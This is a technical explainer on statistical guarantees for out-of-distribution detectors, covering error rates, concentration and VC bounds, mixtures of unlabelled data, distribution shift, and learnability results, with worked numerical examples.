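# Generalisation guarantees for out-of-distribution detectors without labelled outliers

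## Detectors, errors and the ordinary generalisation bound

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector decides whether an input comes from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training classes. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are OOD, or outliers. Detectors are needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its training classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. A generalisation guarantee for a detector is a mathematical bound, given a finite sample, on how often the detector will be wrong on new inputs. Statisticians have known how to prove such bounds for classifiers since the 1970s. The bounds are harder to prove for detectors because their developers seldom have a labelled sample of the outliers that will turn up later.

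### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples so that scientists can notice important environmental changes. Some specimens in a new sample will belong to species outside the training set. On its own, the classifier assigns each of these to a species it was trained on, so scientists draw wrong conclusions from the sample. A detector flags suspicious specimens for a scientist to inspect.

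A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. If a high score means the input looks familiar, the detector accepts x as ID when S(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. (Liu and colleagues give higher scores to stranger inputs, which reverses the inequality.) One simple score is the classifier's highest class probability. With τ = 0.8, the detector accepts a specimen that the classifier identifies as a particular kind of mayfly with probability 0.97, and flags one whose highest class probability is only 0.41.

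The miss rate is the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of ID inputs that it flags as OOD. Raising τ lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate. In the insect example, the scientists might want the detector to flag 95% of the unknown insects, a miss rate of 5%, but they have to spend time at the microscope checking every false alarm.

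The literature uses "false positive rate" for both the false alarm rate and the miss rate, which causes confusion. Liu and colleagues treat an outlier as the positive case, so their false positives are false alarms. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) treats ID as the positive case, so its false positive rate is the miss rate.

FPR95, a standard benchmark figure, follows this second usage. The evaluator sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. FPR95 is the miss rate at that threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used the measure, and 95% is the most common setting according to *In or Out?* (2023). With CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) as the ID data, Du and colleagues report an FPR95 of 1.88%, compared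 with 7.80% for an earlier method.

Another common figure, AUROC, needs no threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the fraction of ID inputs accepted against the miss rate as τ moves through all its values, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random ID input x scores higher than a random outlier x′, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S(x) > S(x′)) + ½ P(S(x) = S(x′))

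If three ID inputs have scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two outliers have scores 0.5 and 0.3, the ID input scores higher in five of the six ID-outlier pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A perfect score function has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC is useful for comparing score functions, but a user has to pick a threshold, and AUROC does not give the miss rate at that threshold.

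None of these figures depends on how common outliers are, but the fraction of alarms that are genuine does. The outlier share π is the fraction of OOD inputs in a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. Suppose a detector has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 5% each. At π = 1%, 10,000 inputs include 100 outliers. The detector catches 95 of them and also flags 495 ID inputs, so only about one alarm in six is genuine. At π = 50%, 95% of alarms are genuine. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports average precision, a measure based on the fraction of alarms that are genuine, separately for each outlier share.

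### One extra class, one total risk

A user of the insect classifier needs to know when a specimen is foreign, but the detector does not have to identify its species. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore put all outliers into one extra class, K+1, where K is the number of training classes. A single function h can then both classify inputs and detect outliers, by outputting a number from 1 to K for an input it accepts and K+1 for one it flags. Training data may carry two sorts of label. A class label gives an input's category, and a membership label records only whether the input is ID or OOD.

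A loss function puts a price on each wrong answer, and the risk of h is its expected loss on a new input. In the simplest version every error costs 1 and every correct answer 0, so that risk is just the probability of error. When a fraction π of the inputs are outliers, the total risk splits into two parts:

R(h) = (1 − π) · R_in(h) + π · R_out(h)

R_in is the risk on ID inputs and R_out the risk on outliers. With the 0–1 loss, R_out is the miss rate, and R_in is the false-alarm rate plus the rate at which h accepts an ID input but misclassifies it. If the insect classifier flags 5% of the known insects, names the wrong species for another 3%, and misses 20% of the foreign ones, then R_in is 0.08 and R_out is 0.20. If a tenth of the specimens are foreign, its total risk is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.092.

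Because of the weighting, a function that never raises an alarm has a total risk of only 0.01 when outliers make up 1% of the inputs, even though it misses every outlier. A bound on the total risk is therefore weak evidence about misses when outliers are rare, so it makes sense to look for separate bounds on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

### From a sample average to a guarantee

If π = 0, the second term disappears and, as Fang and colleagues note, ordinary supervised learning remains. The standard argument for that case starts with a single classifier h, fixed before anyone looks at the data. The empirical risk, R̂_in(h), is the average over n labelled ID inputs of a score that is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Each score is 1 with probability R_in(h), so the expected value of the empirical risk is R_in(h). A concentration inequality bounds how far a sample average,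 here the empirical risk, is likely to lie from its expected value.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is the usual choice. For independent draws with losses between 0 and 1,

P( |R̂_in(h) − R_in(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

This proof sketch follows the textbook by Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. We multiply the deviation of the summed losses by a positive number λ and take the exponential. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so we only need to bound the mean of this exponential. The exponential of a sum is a product, and because the draws are independent, its mean is the product of the factors' means, each of which is at most exp(λ²/8). Choosing λ = 4ε makes the bound as small as possible and gives exp(−2nε²). The factor of 2 in front of the bound covers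 deviations in both directions.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the error that the guarantee tolerates and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 737.8, so 738 labelled inputs are enough to estimate the risk of h to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If the only concern is underestimating the risk, the one-sided version requires 600. Chebyshev's inequality, an older bound that relies on the variance alone, would require 2,000. The sample size is much less sensitive to δ than to ε. Cutting δ to 0.005 raises it from 738 to 1,199, while halving ε raises it to 2,952. It does not depend on the complexity of h, so a deep network and a one-line rule need the same 738 inputs, as long as each is fixed before the sample is drawn.

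That last condition fails in training, where the classifier is chosen using the same data. In an extreme example from Seldin, the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The sample covers n of the 2n students, and the candidate rules include every possible mapping from ID numbers to answers. Some rule therefore fits the sample perfectly, but it can only guess for the other n students, so its true risk is at least 1/4 while its empirical risk is zero.

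Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each classifier taken singly. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes this as a guarantee that few samples are misleading about any given classifier. But the misleading samples may differ between classifiers, and together they may cover nearly every sample that could be drawn. An easy solution is to test the finished classifier on fresh data, where the figure of 738 applies again. If one uses the fresh data to choose among M finished candidates, the failure probabilities add up (the union bound) and ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2M/δ). A thousand candidates then need 2,120 inputs, less than three times as many as a single classifier.

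Most training procedures search an infinite set of classifiers, so a bound that depends on the number of classifiers, M, is useless for them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by using the fact that classifiers differ on a finite sample only in the labels they give to its points. Their argument introduces a second sample of the same size n. If a classifier's empirical risk on the first sample is far from its true risk, it is probably also far from its empirical risk on the second. It is therefore enough to compare the two empirical risks, which depend only on the labels given to these 2n points. Even an infinite set of classifiers can label the points in only finitely many ways, so the union bound can be taken over labellings instead of classifiers.

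The VC dimension d limits the number of patterns. A set of two-way classifiers, such as detectors that label inputs ID or OOD, shatters a group of points if it can produce every possible labelling of the group, and d is the size of the largest group it shatters. Detectors that share one score function and differ only in τ have d = 1, because no threshold can accept the lower-scoring of two inputs and flag the higher-scoring one. Linear classifiers on p measurements have d = p + 1. When 2n is larger than d, the number of patterns on 2n points is at most (2en/d)^d, which grows like a power of n, while the failure probability for each pattern shrinks exponentially.

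The result is uniform convergence, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risks of all classifiers in the set are simultaneously within ε of their true risks. The learner can then use empirical risk minimisation, picking the classifier ĥ with the fewest errors on the sample. The true risk of ĥ exceeds its empirical risk by at most ε. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best classifier in the set, h*, and the empirical risk of h* exceeds its true risk by at most ε. So the true risk of ĥ is at most 2ε above that of h*. For two-way classification with the 0–1 loss, a finite VC dimension is also necessary. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents this as the central result of the field.

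The explicit constants are discouraging. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses the bound

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + √( (8/n) · [ d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ] )

and describes it as intentionally conservative for small samples. For a linear classifier on ten measurements (d = 11), with ε and δ at 0.05 as before, it requires about 447,000 labelled inputs.

### Realisable and agnostic sample sizes

Theorists mostly care about how the sample size scales, and there the answer depends on whether the set contains a perfect classifier. The realisable case assumes that some classifier in the set makes no errors. The agnostic case makes no such assumption, and the aim is to come within ε of the best one available. Up to constant factors the sample sizes are:

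- realisable: (d + log(1/δ)) / ε
- agnostic: (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

At ε = 0.05 the leading terms are 20d in the realisable case and 400d in the agnostic case. The realisable case needs fewer draws because a single mistake rules out a candidate. A classifier with true risk above ε makes no mistakes in n draws with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). For one fixed classifier, 60 draws without an error are enough to rule out a risk above 5% at 95% confidence. In the agnostic case every candidate makes mistakes, so the learner must distinguish error rates that differ by ε. This takes about 1/ε² draws, because the noise in each average is of order 1/√n.

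No cleverer algorithm can beat the realisable rate, and the reason is easy to see from a construction in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016). Put probability 1 − 4ε on one point and spread the remaining 4ε evenly over d rare points that the set can label in any way. A learner that has seen only half of the rare points must guess on the other half, and its expected error is already ε. Since a draw hits a rare point only with probability 4ε, seeing half of them takes on the order of d/ε draws. Matching this from above took decades, because the standard analysis of empirical risk minimisation leaves an extra logarithmic factor, which *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) finally removed with a different algorithm. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": δ is the "probably" and ε the "approximately".)

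Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, closed the remaining gap between the two cases. If L* is the risk of the best classifier in the set, their algorithm comes within a constant multiple of

√( L*(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n

of L*, and no algorithm can do better by more than a constant. When L* is zero this is the realisable rate, when L* is large it is the agnostic one, and a nearly perfect classifier in the set is almost as good as a perfect one. The constant in their theorem is in the hundreds of millions, so the result settles the scaling and is no help in choosing an actual n.

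Fixed, noise-free labels, such as the species of an insect, do not always bring back the faster rate. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recall a 2014 result that 1/ε² persists even with such labels if classifiers in the set can disagree with one another on an unlimited number of points, as linear classifiers can.

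### The premises

All of these results need independent draws. Without independence, the mean of the product in Hoeffding's proof does not split into a product of means, and Seldin notes that the sample average of dependent data may not approach the true average. The draws must also come from the distribution on which the classifier is judged. Seldin's example of a mismatch is a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Finally, the loss must be observable on every draw, which requires the correct label. A labelled ID sample can satisfy all three premises for R_in. For R_out, they require independent draws from the outliers that the detector will face, each with a membership label, but in practice that sample is usually unlabelled, drawn from somewhere else, or missing.

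## What changes when the outliers are unlabelled, shifted or absent

A developer who wants to bound the miss rate may have identified outliers, an unsorted mixture of ID and OOD inputs, outliers from a different source than those the detector will face, or no outliers at all. The usual way to prove a bound is to average the losses on a sample and apply a concentration inequality to the average. This works unchanged with identified outliers, but fails at a different step in each of the other three situations. Until the discussion of tuning below, we assume that the developer fixed the detector before drawing the sample.

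### Identified outliers

Suppose a scientist confirms that each of m insect specimens is foreign but does not identify their species. The membership label is enough to compute the loss, because all outliers go into class K+1. The loss is 1 when the detector accepts a specimen and 0 when it flags one. If the m specimens are independent draws from the outliers that the detector will face, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the miss rate just as it did to the ID risk.

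The total risk combines the two estimates. If each may fail with probability δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated total risk is off by at most

(1 − π) · √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ) + π · √( ln(4/δ) / (2m) )

Enlarging either sample, ID inputs or outliers, reduces only that sample's error term. With a million ID inputs, 100 outliers and δ = 0.05, the estimate of the ID risk is accurate to within 0.0015. The estimate of the miss rate is accurate only to within 0.15, and even a billion ID inputs would not improve that.

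The same holds when the developer learns the detector from the two samples. Statisticians call this problem Neyman-Pearson classification, where the goal is to minimise the miss rate while keeping the false-alarm rate under a cap. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, recall that a learned detector's false-alarm rate exceeds the cap by order 1/√n, and its miss rate exceeds the best achievable one by order 1/√m. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) confirms that the inverse-square-root rate is the best possible for a broad type of detector class. Kalan and Kpotufe (2023), in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, proved a lower bound on the excess miss rate. When all the outliers come from the right distribution, this bound is of order √(d/m), regardless of the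 number of ID inputs.

### An unlabelled mixture

Now suppose the scientist has m unlabelled specimens from the river, a fraction π of them foreign. When the detector accepts a specimen, it is correct if the species is known and a miss if the species is foreign. Without labels, the scientist cannot observe the loss on each specimen and so cannot compute the average loss.

Acceptance is still observable. Let a be the fraction of ID inputs that the detector accepts (one minus the false-alarm rate), b the fraction of the mixture that it accepts, and M the miss rate. Every accepted input in the mixture is either ID or OOD, so b = (1 − π)a + πM, and therefore

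M = (b − (1 − π)a) / π

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive this identity for problems in which only one class has labels and the rest of the data is a mixture. (Their α is the share of the labelled class in the mixture, which is 1 − π here.)

If π = 0.1, a = 0.95 and M = 0.20, then b = 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875. With the same a, a detector that caught every outlier would have b = 0.855, and one that missed every outlier would have b = 0.955. The full range of miss rates changes b by only 0.1, so any sampling error in b is ten times larger in the estimate of M. With m = 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives ±0.014 for b at 95% confidence. That becomes ±0.14 for M, even if the value of a is exact, so the scientist learns only that the miss rate lies between 6% and 34%.

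The mixture contains about 1,000 outliers, and if someone picked them out, the same inequality would give ±0.043. (Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. A normal approximation gives about ±0.065 for the mixture and ±0.025 for the identified outliers, which narrows both intervals but leaves most of the difference.) In general the interval from the mixture is 1/√π times as wide as the one from the same outliers with membership labels. For 10,000 inputs, with a again exact:

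| Outlier share π | Outliers in the mixture | Error in M, unlabelled | Error in M, outliers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | ±0.027 | ±0.019 |
| 10% | 1,000 | ±0.14 | ±0.043 |
| 1% | 100 | ±1.4 | ±0.14 |

In the last row the unlabelled mixture gives no information at all, because every possible miss rate lies within the interval.

The estimate of M is nearly as sensitive to errors in a, since the identity multiplies them by (1 − π)/π, which is 9 in the example. If a also comes from a sample of 10,000, the error in M can reach ±0.28. More ID data will reduce the sampling error but not a systematic one. If the developer estimates a as 0.97 when it is really 0.95, the estimate of M drops from 0.20 to 0.02, and a mediocre detector looks excellent. That can easily happen when the developer measures a on the detector's training inputs, which it tends to score as more familiar than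 fresh ones. Liu and colleagues, whose detector was an ensemble of decision trees, avoided this in their experiments by scoring each ID training input only with trees that had not used it. The same error arises if the ID inputs in the mixture differ from those in the clean sample, for instance because the scientist collected them in another season.

The identity also requires π, and the miss rate M = a − (a − b)/π is sensitive to its value. In the example, a − b is 0.075, so assuming that π is 0.08 gives a miss rate of about 1%, while assuming that it is 0.12 gives about 33%. The two samples cannot determine π. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) points out that neither the share of a novel class nor its distribution is identifiable without additional assumptions.

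Comparing two detectors' miss rates can be easier than measuring either one. If both detectors accept the same fraction of ID inputs, the one that accepts less of the mixture has the lower miss rate, whatever π is. If their false-alarm rates differ, the comparison depends on π. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) ranks classifiers by a proxy for overall accuracy that needs no labelled negatives, but computing the proxy requires a known or estimated class share.

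*Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (Le, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2023) sets out the same subtraction for general loss functions, not just error counts. The method computes the average loss on the mixture as if every input were OOD, then subtracts (1 − π) times the average loss on the ID sample, also treated as if it were OOD. The result estimates π · R_out, which is the term that appears in the total risk. There is no division by π, so an error of ±0.014 in b stays ±0.014 in the total risk. A mixture can therefore support a fairly tight bound on the total risk even when it provides almost no information about the miss rate.

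### AUROC on a mixture

AUROC behaves in the same way. Compare a random ID input with a random input from the mixture. With probability 1 − π the second input is also ID, and the first scores higher half the time (counting ties as half). With probability π it is an outlier, and the first scores higher with probability equal to the true AUROC. So

mixture AUROC = (1 − π)/2 + π × true AUROC

At π = 0.1, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 has a mixture AUROC of 0.545, while a perfect detector has 0.55 and a useless one 0.5. A developer who treats the whole mixture as outliers will therefore badly underrate a good detector. Solving for the true AUROC removes this bias but increases the sampling error tenfold. Hoeffding's inequality extends to AUROC with the smaller of the two sample sizes in place of n, so with 10,000 ID inputs and 10,000 from the mixture, the error is ±0.014 before the correction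 and ±0.14 after it. A true AUROC of 0.95 is then hard to tell from one of 0.82. With 1,000 identified outliers, the error would be ±0.043.

Jain and colleagues also treat the case where the supposedly clean ID sample contains some outliers. The formula then divides by the difference between the outlier shares of the mixture and the ID sample. If 10% of the mixture and 2% of the ID sample are outliers, it divides by 0.08, which multiplies errors by 12.5. If the two shares are equal, the samples provide no information about the detector, however large they are.

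Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, predict AUROC without using π. They note that the scores on a mixture usually form two humps. They measure the distance between the humps and convert it to an AUROC with a regression line. They fitted that line on 150 outlier datasets with membership labels, so the prediction is reliable only if the same relation holds for new outliers. Their mixtures contained as many outliers as ID inputs. Two of their three ways of finding the humps do worse when one group is much larger than the other, as is normal in deployment.

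### Tuning a detector on the sample that judges it

According to Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, nearly all modern detectors have parameters that developers must set, usually on a sample of outliers. If the developer then reports the miss rate on that same sample, the bound for a fixed detector no longer applies because the detector was chosen using the sample, as happens when a classifier is evaluated on its training data.

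How much this loosens the bound depends on what the developer tuned. If the developer fixed the score function and tuned only the threshold τ, the bound stays the same. In 1990, Pascal Massart proved a refinement of Hoeffding's inequality that bounds the largest gap between the empirical and true score distributions over all thresholds at once, with the same right-hand side, 2 exp(−2nε²). The figure of ±0.043 for 1,000 identified outliers therefore holds for any choice of τ. Liu and colleagues use this inequality to select a threshold on a mixture.

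Choosing among score functions widens the margin of error. For 1,000 candidate settings, the union bound increases it from ±0.043 to ±0.073, and on the 10,000-input mixture with π = 0.1, from ±0.14 to ±0.23. A developer who trains a whole network on the sample has to use the VC dimension or a similar measure instead, which requires very large samples.

On a mixture, the tuned estimate can also be negative. If the detector accepts 85% of the sampled mixture in the running example, the formula gives a miss rate of −5%. A training procedure that minimises the corrected risk will favour detectors with such negative estimates, and Le and colleagues warn that negative empirical risks can lead to serious overfitting. A common fix is to replace negative values with zero, but this introduces a bias. Judging the finished detector on a fresh sample avoids the problem, if there are enough outliers to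 split.

### Outliers from another distribution

In practice, the identified outliers often come from a different source than the ones the detector will encounter in use, such as another river, a public dataset or a simulation. If the draws are independent and every loss is observable, Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but the average concentrates around the miss rate for outliers from that source. This may differ from the miss rate the developer wants, which is the rate for the outliers the detector will encounter.

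A small example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the detector uses one measurement, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in every group. The mean is 0 for ID inputs, 4 for the sampled outliers and 2 for future outliers. Flagging everything above 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and no other rule with that rate misses fewer outliers in either group. The detector misses 1% of the sampled outliers and 36% of the future ones. With 10,000 sampled outliers, the developer would report with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 2.5%. Collecting more of them would move this bound closer to 1%, even though the detector will miss 36% of future outliers.

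Here the sampled outliers were sufficient to find the best detector but could not be used to measure its performance. Kalan and Kpotufe use a similar pair of distributions to show that very different outliers can lead to the same optimal rule. When the optimal rules differ, the learned detector is also worse. Their lower bound for learning from shifted outliers contains a fixed gap that remains no matter how many shifted outliers are available.

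Benchmarks suggest that such gaps are common. Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as the ID data and tested ODIN, a well-known detector, on 150 outlier datasets. Its AUROC ranged from about 57% to 100%. Any one of those datasets would have given a tight confidence interval, but many of the intervals would not have overlapped. Mondal and colleagues tuned several leading detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. A detector's FPR95 varied considerably with the tuning set, sometimes enough to change which detector performed best.

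A shift in the ID data can similarly raise the false-alarm rate. Kalan and colleagues note that a detector that keeps its false-alarm rate within a limit under one ID distribution may exceed that limit under another.

### Why unlabelled inputs do not close the gap

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, though often easy to collect, cannot in general correct an estimate made on the old one. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so the developer knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in the old environment and the exact distribution of inputs in the new one. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the new environment is identifiable if and only if these distributions, together with the developer's assumptions about the shift, leave only one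 possibility for how labels depend on inputs there.

One direction is immediate, because a known relation between inputs and labels determines every classifier's error. For the other, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two different relations, P and Q, that both fit everything the developer knows. Take a classifier that answers 0 where class 1 is more probable under P than under Q, and 1 where it is less probable. Its error is strictly higher under P than under Q. The available data are the same in both cases, so no method can return the right error in both.

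The same paper illustrates the problem using two standard assumptions. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. Suppose two insect species, A and B, are equally common in the training data, and 10% of A and 60% of B are dark. A classifier that calls every dark specimen B and every pale one A has an error of 25%. In a new sample, the share of dark specimens has risen from 35% to 50%. The colours in this sample fit both kinds of shift equally well, but the error depends on which one occurred. If it is label shift, B now makes up 80% of the insects and the error is 34%. If it is covariate shift, the error is about 23%.

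In its standard form, neither assumption helps a detector, because both corrections reweight labelled examples from the old environment, which contains no examples of class K+1.

The impossibility result does not apply to the mixture identity because the identity assumes a known π and an unchanged ID distribution. These assumptions fix the probability that an input x is an outlier at 1 − (1 − π)p_in(x)/p_mix(x), where p_in and p_mix are the densities of the ID data and the mixture. Without π, this probability is undetermined. If another 5% of the specimens in the earlier mixture, with π = 0.1 and M = 0.20, were also foreign but belonged to species that look exactly like the known ones, π would be 0.15 and the miss rate would be 0.45. The distribution of inputs would be the same, so no quantity of unlabelled specimens could reveal the difference.

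The theorem does not rule out methods that work on many shifts, and Garg and colleagues also propose one. It sets a confidence threshold so that the fraction of old inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate, then predicts the error on new inputs from the fraction that fall below the same threshold. On re-collected versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the prediction was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the new inputs belonged to subgroups absent from training, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a known class, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset. Those subgroups are the closest thing to outliers in their tests, and every method they compared did markedly worse on them.

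Han, Qu and colleagues (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026) extend the argument from measuring a classifier to setting its thresholds. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible classes. The set must include the true class with a given probability, and this must hold for each class separately. They construct two environments that have identical unlabelled inputs but require different thresholds. A rule that uses no new labels can meet the coverage requirement in both environments only by returning needlessly large sets in one of them. In the extreme case, the rule always returns every class, which meets the requirement but is useless, like a detector that flags every input.

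Labels from the new environment remove the difficulty, and the number needed is ordinary. Han and colleagues' procedure needs on the order of log(K)/ε² labelled examples per class to bring every threshold within ε of its ideal value, and they show that no fixed allocation of labels across the classes can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The procedure also needs a minimum number of examples to set a useful threshold at all, which is 117 per class for ten classes, 95% coverage and 95% confidence.

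### No outliers at all

With no outliers and no mixture, m is zero, so a concentration bound on the miss rate has no average to apply to. 738 fresh ID inputs are still enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within five percentage points. But the miss rate could be anywhere from 0, if every future outlier falls outside the region the detector accepts, to 1, if they all fall inside it, and the ID sample would look the same in either case. Unless the developer assumes something about where outliers can lie, only a detector that flags every input has a guaranteed miss rate below 1. The positive results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) all rest on assumptions about the ID or OOD distribution.

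## Guarantees from in-distribution data alone

A developer who has no outliers must assume something about where outliers can lie. In learning theory, this assumption is a set of allowed domains, each consisting of an ID and an OOD distribution. The developer knows which domains are allowed but not which one is real, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them. If the set is too broad, no algorithm can meet the guarantee, and most of the theory is about how much the set must exclude.

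### What it means for detection to be learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, took up a question that Fang and others had posed a year earlier, in work that used an auxiliary distribution in place of real outliers. In their definition, a learning algorithm A receives a sample S of n ID inputs with class labels. It returns a function h from a fixed set H, and h assigns each new input to a class or flags it. Detection is learnable if there is an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n), falling to zero as n grows, such that for every allowed domain

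E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n)

Here R is the total risk, the expectation is over samples, and inf R(h) is the lowest risk that functions in H can reach or approach. Outliers count towards R although S contains none, and the same ε(n) must hold for every allowed domain. By Markov's inequality, the excess risk is above ε with probability at most ε(n)/ε, which links this to the usual form with ε and δ.

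The ID sample also gives no information about the outlier share π. Fang and colleagues therefore mostly require the inequality to hold for every π, which is a very demanding condition.

### Why overlap makes learning impossible

Since the algorithm never receives π, it returns the same function whatever π is. The total risk weights ID inputs by 1 − π and outliers by π, so its expected value is a straight line when plotted against π. For detection to be learnable, this line must approach the lowest achievable risk at every π. That can only happen if the lowest achievable risk is itself a straight line:

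inf R(h) = (1 − π) · inf R_in(h) + π · inf R_out(h)

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. They prove that it is necessary in general, and also sufficient when there is only one allowed domain.

The linear condition fails when ID and OOD data overlap. For example, a detector might use one measurement, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for ID inputs and uniform between 0.8 and 1.8 for outliers. A fifth of each group then falls between 0.8 and 1. A detector that accepts inputs in this range raises no false alarms but misses 20% of outliers, so its total risk is 0.2π. A detector that flags them catches every outlier but also flags 20% of ID inputs, so its total risk is 0.2(1 − π). The lowest achievable risk is the smaller of the two, which rises from 0 at π = 0 to 0.1 at π = 0.5 and falls back towards 0 as π approaches 1. The linear condition requires it to be 0 for every π, because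 R_in and R_out can each be 0 separately.

The accepting detector is therefore almost 0.2 above the optimum when nearly all inputs are outliers, and the flagging detector is 0.2 above it when there are none. A detector that accepts half of the stretch is about 0.1 above the optimum in both cases. More ID data will not help, because even the exact ID distribution does not determine which detector is better.

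Fang and colleagues give the full general proof in the 2024 journal version, and it uses the same argument. Suppose H contains functions with R_in as close to 0 as desired, and others with R_out as close to 0 as desired. For R_out, a function that flags every input is enough. Then the right-hand side of the linear condition is 0. If the distributions overlap, both densities are at least some constant c > 0 on a region of positive volume v. A function either flags an input in this region, which is wrong for ID inputs, or accepts it, which is wrong for outliers. With the 0–1 loss, every function therefore has a total risk of at least c · v · min(π, 1 − π). This is positive for every π strictly between 0 and 1, so the left-hand side is not 0 and the condition fails.

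If every domain is allowed, the ID and outlier distributions will overlap in some of them. When one function in H accepts an input x and another flags it, one allowed domain has every ID input and every outlier equal to x. The two distributions then overlap completely, so detection is not learnable for any H containing two functions that flag different inputs. In ordinary classification, by contrast, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning under every distribution.

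Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on π. Two possible outlier distributions may overlap the ID data in different places and so require different rankings of the inputs, and an ID sample is not enough to determine which one the detector will face.

### Separated data and functions that are too simple

When the in-distribution and outlier distributions overlap, no detector can catch every outlier without false alarms, even if both distributions are known exactly. A natural restriction is therefore to allow only domains where the two have disjoint supports. The support of a distribution is the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability, which is roughly where its inputs can occur.

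Fang and colleagues prove that this is still not enough if H has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and puts no limit on how many inputs a function may accept. For example, H might contain only detectors that accept every measurement below some threshold. If all ID inputs measure 2 and all outliers measure 1, no threshold accepts the ID inputs and flags the outliers. The best detector in H then accepts everything or flags everything, with a total risk of min(π, 1 − π). This risk is again not linear in π, this time because H is too simple.

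The same thing happens at any finite VC dimension d. Take d + 2 inputs that are all accepted by some function in H. They can always be divided into accepted and flagged inputs, with at least one of each, in a way that no function in H can produce. Let the accepted inputs be ID and the flagged inputs be outliers. Any one of these outliers might be the only kind that occurs, so a successful algorithm would have to return a function that flags each of them and accepts all the ID inputs, but H contains no such function.

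A fully connected neural network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so the result applies to it, including when it uses a standard score such as the highest class probability. Fang and colleagues conclude that some network architecture makes detection learnable on all separated domains if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, larger networks also make detection learnable on these domains.

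Digital images meet this condition, but only formally. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. If the data are separated, an algorithm that accepts only the images in its training sample will never miss an outlier. Its expected false-alarm rate is at most k/(en), where k is the number of possible inputs, n is the sample size and e ≈ 2.718. This bound is uninformative until n is of the order of k.

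### Two restrictions under which detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues prove that if inputs are bounded and only finitely many ID distributions are possible, each with any number of OOD distributions, then detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that for each ID distribution and each ε > 0, H contains a single function that is within ε of the best on ID inputs and also within ε of the best on outliers, for every OOD distribution that can accompany that ID distribution. When the condition holds, the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Roughly, a large enough sample identifies the ID distribution, and the algorithm then chooses the function that suits it.

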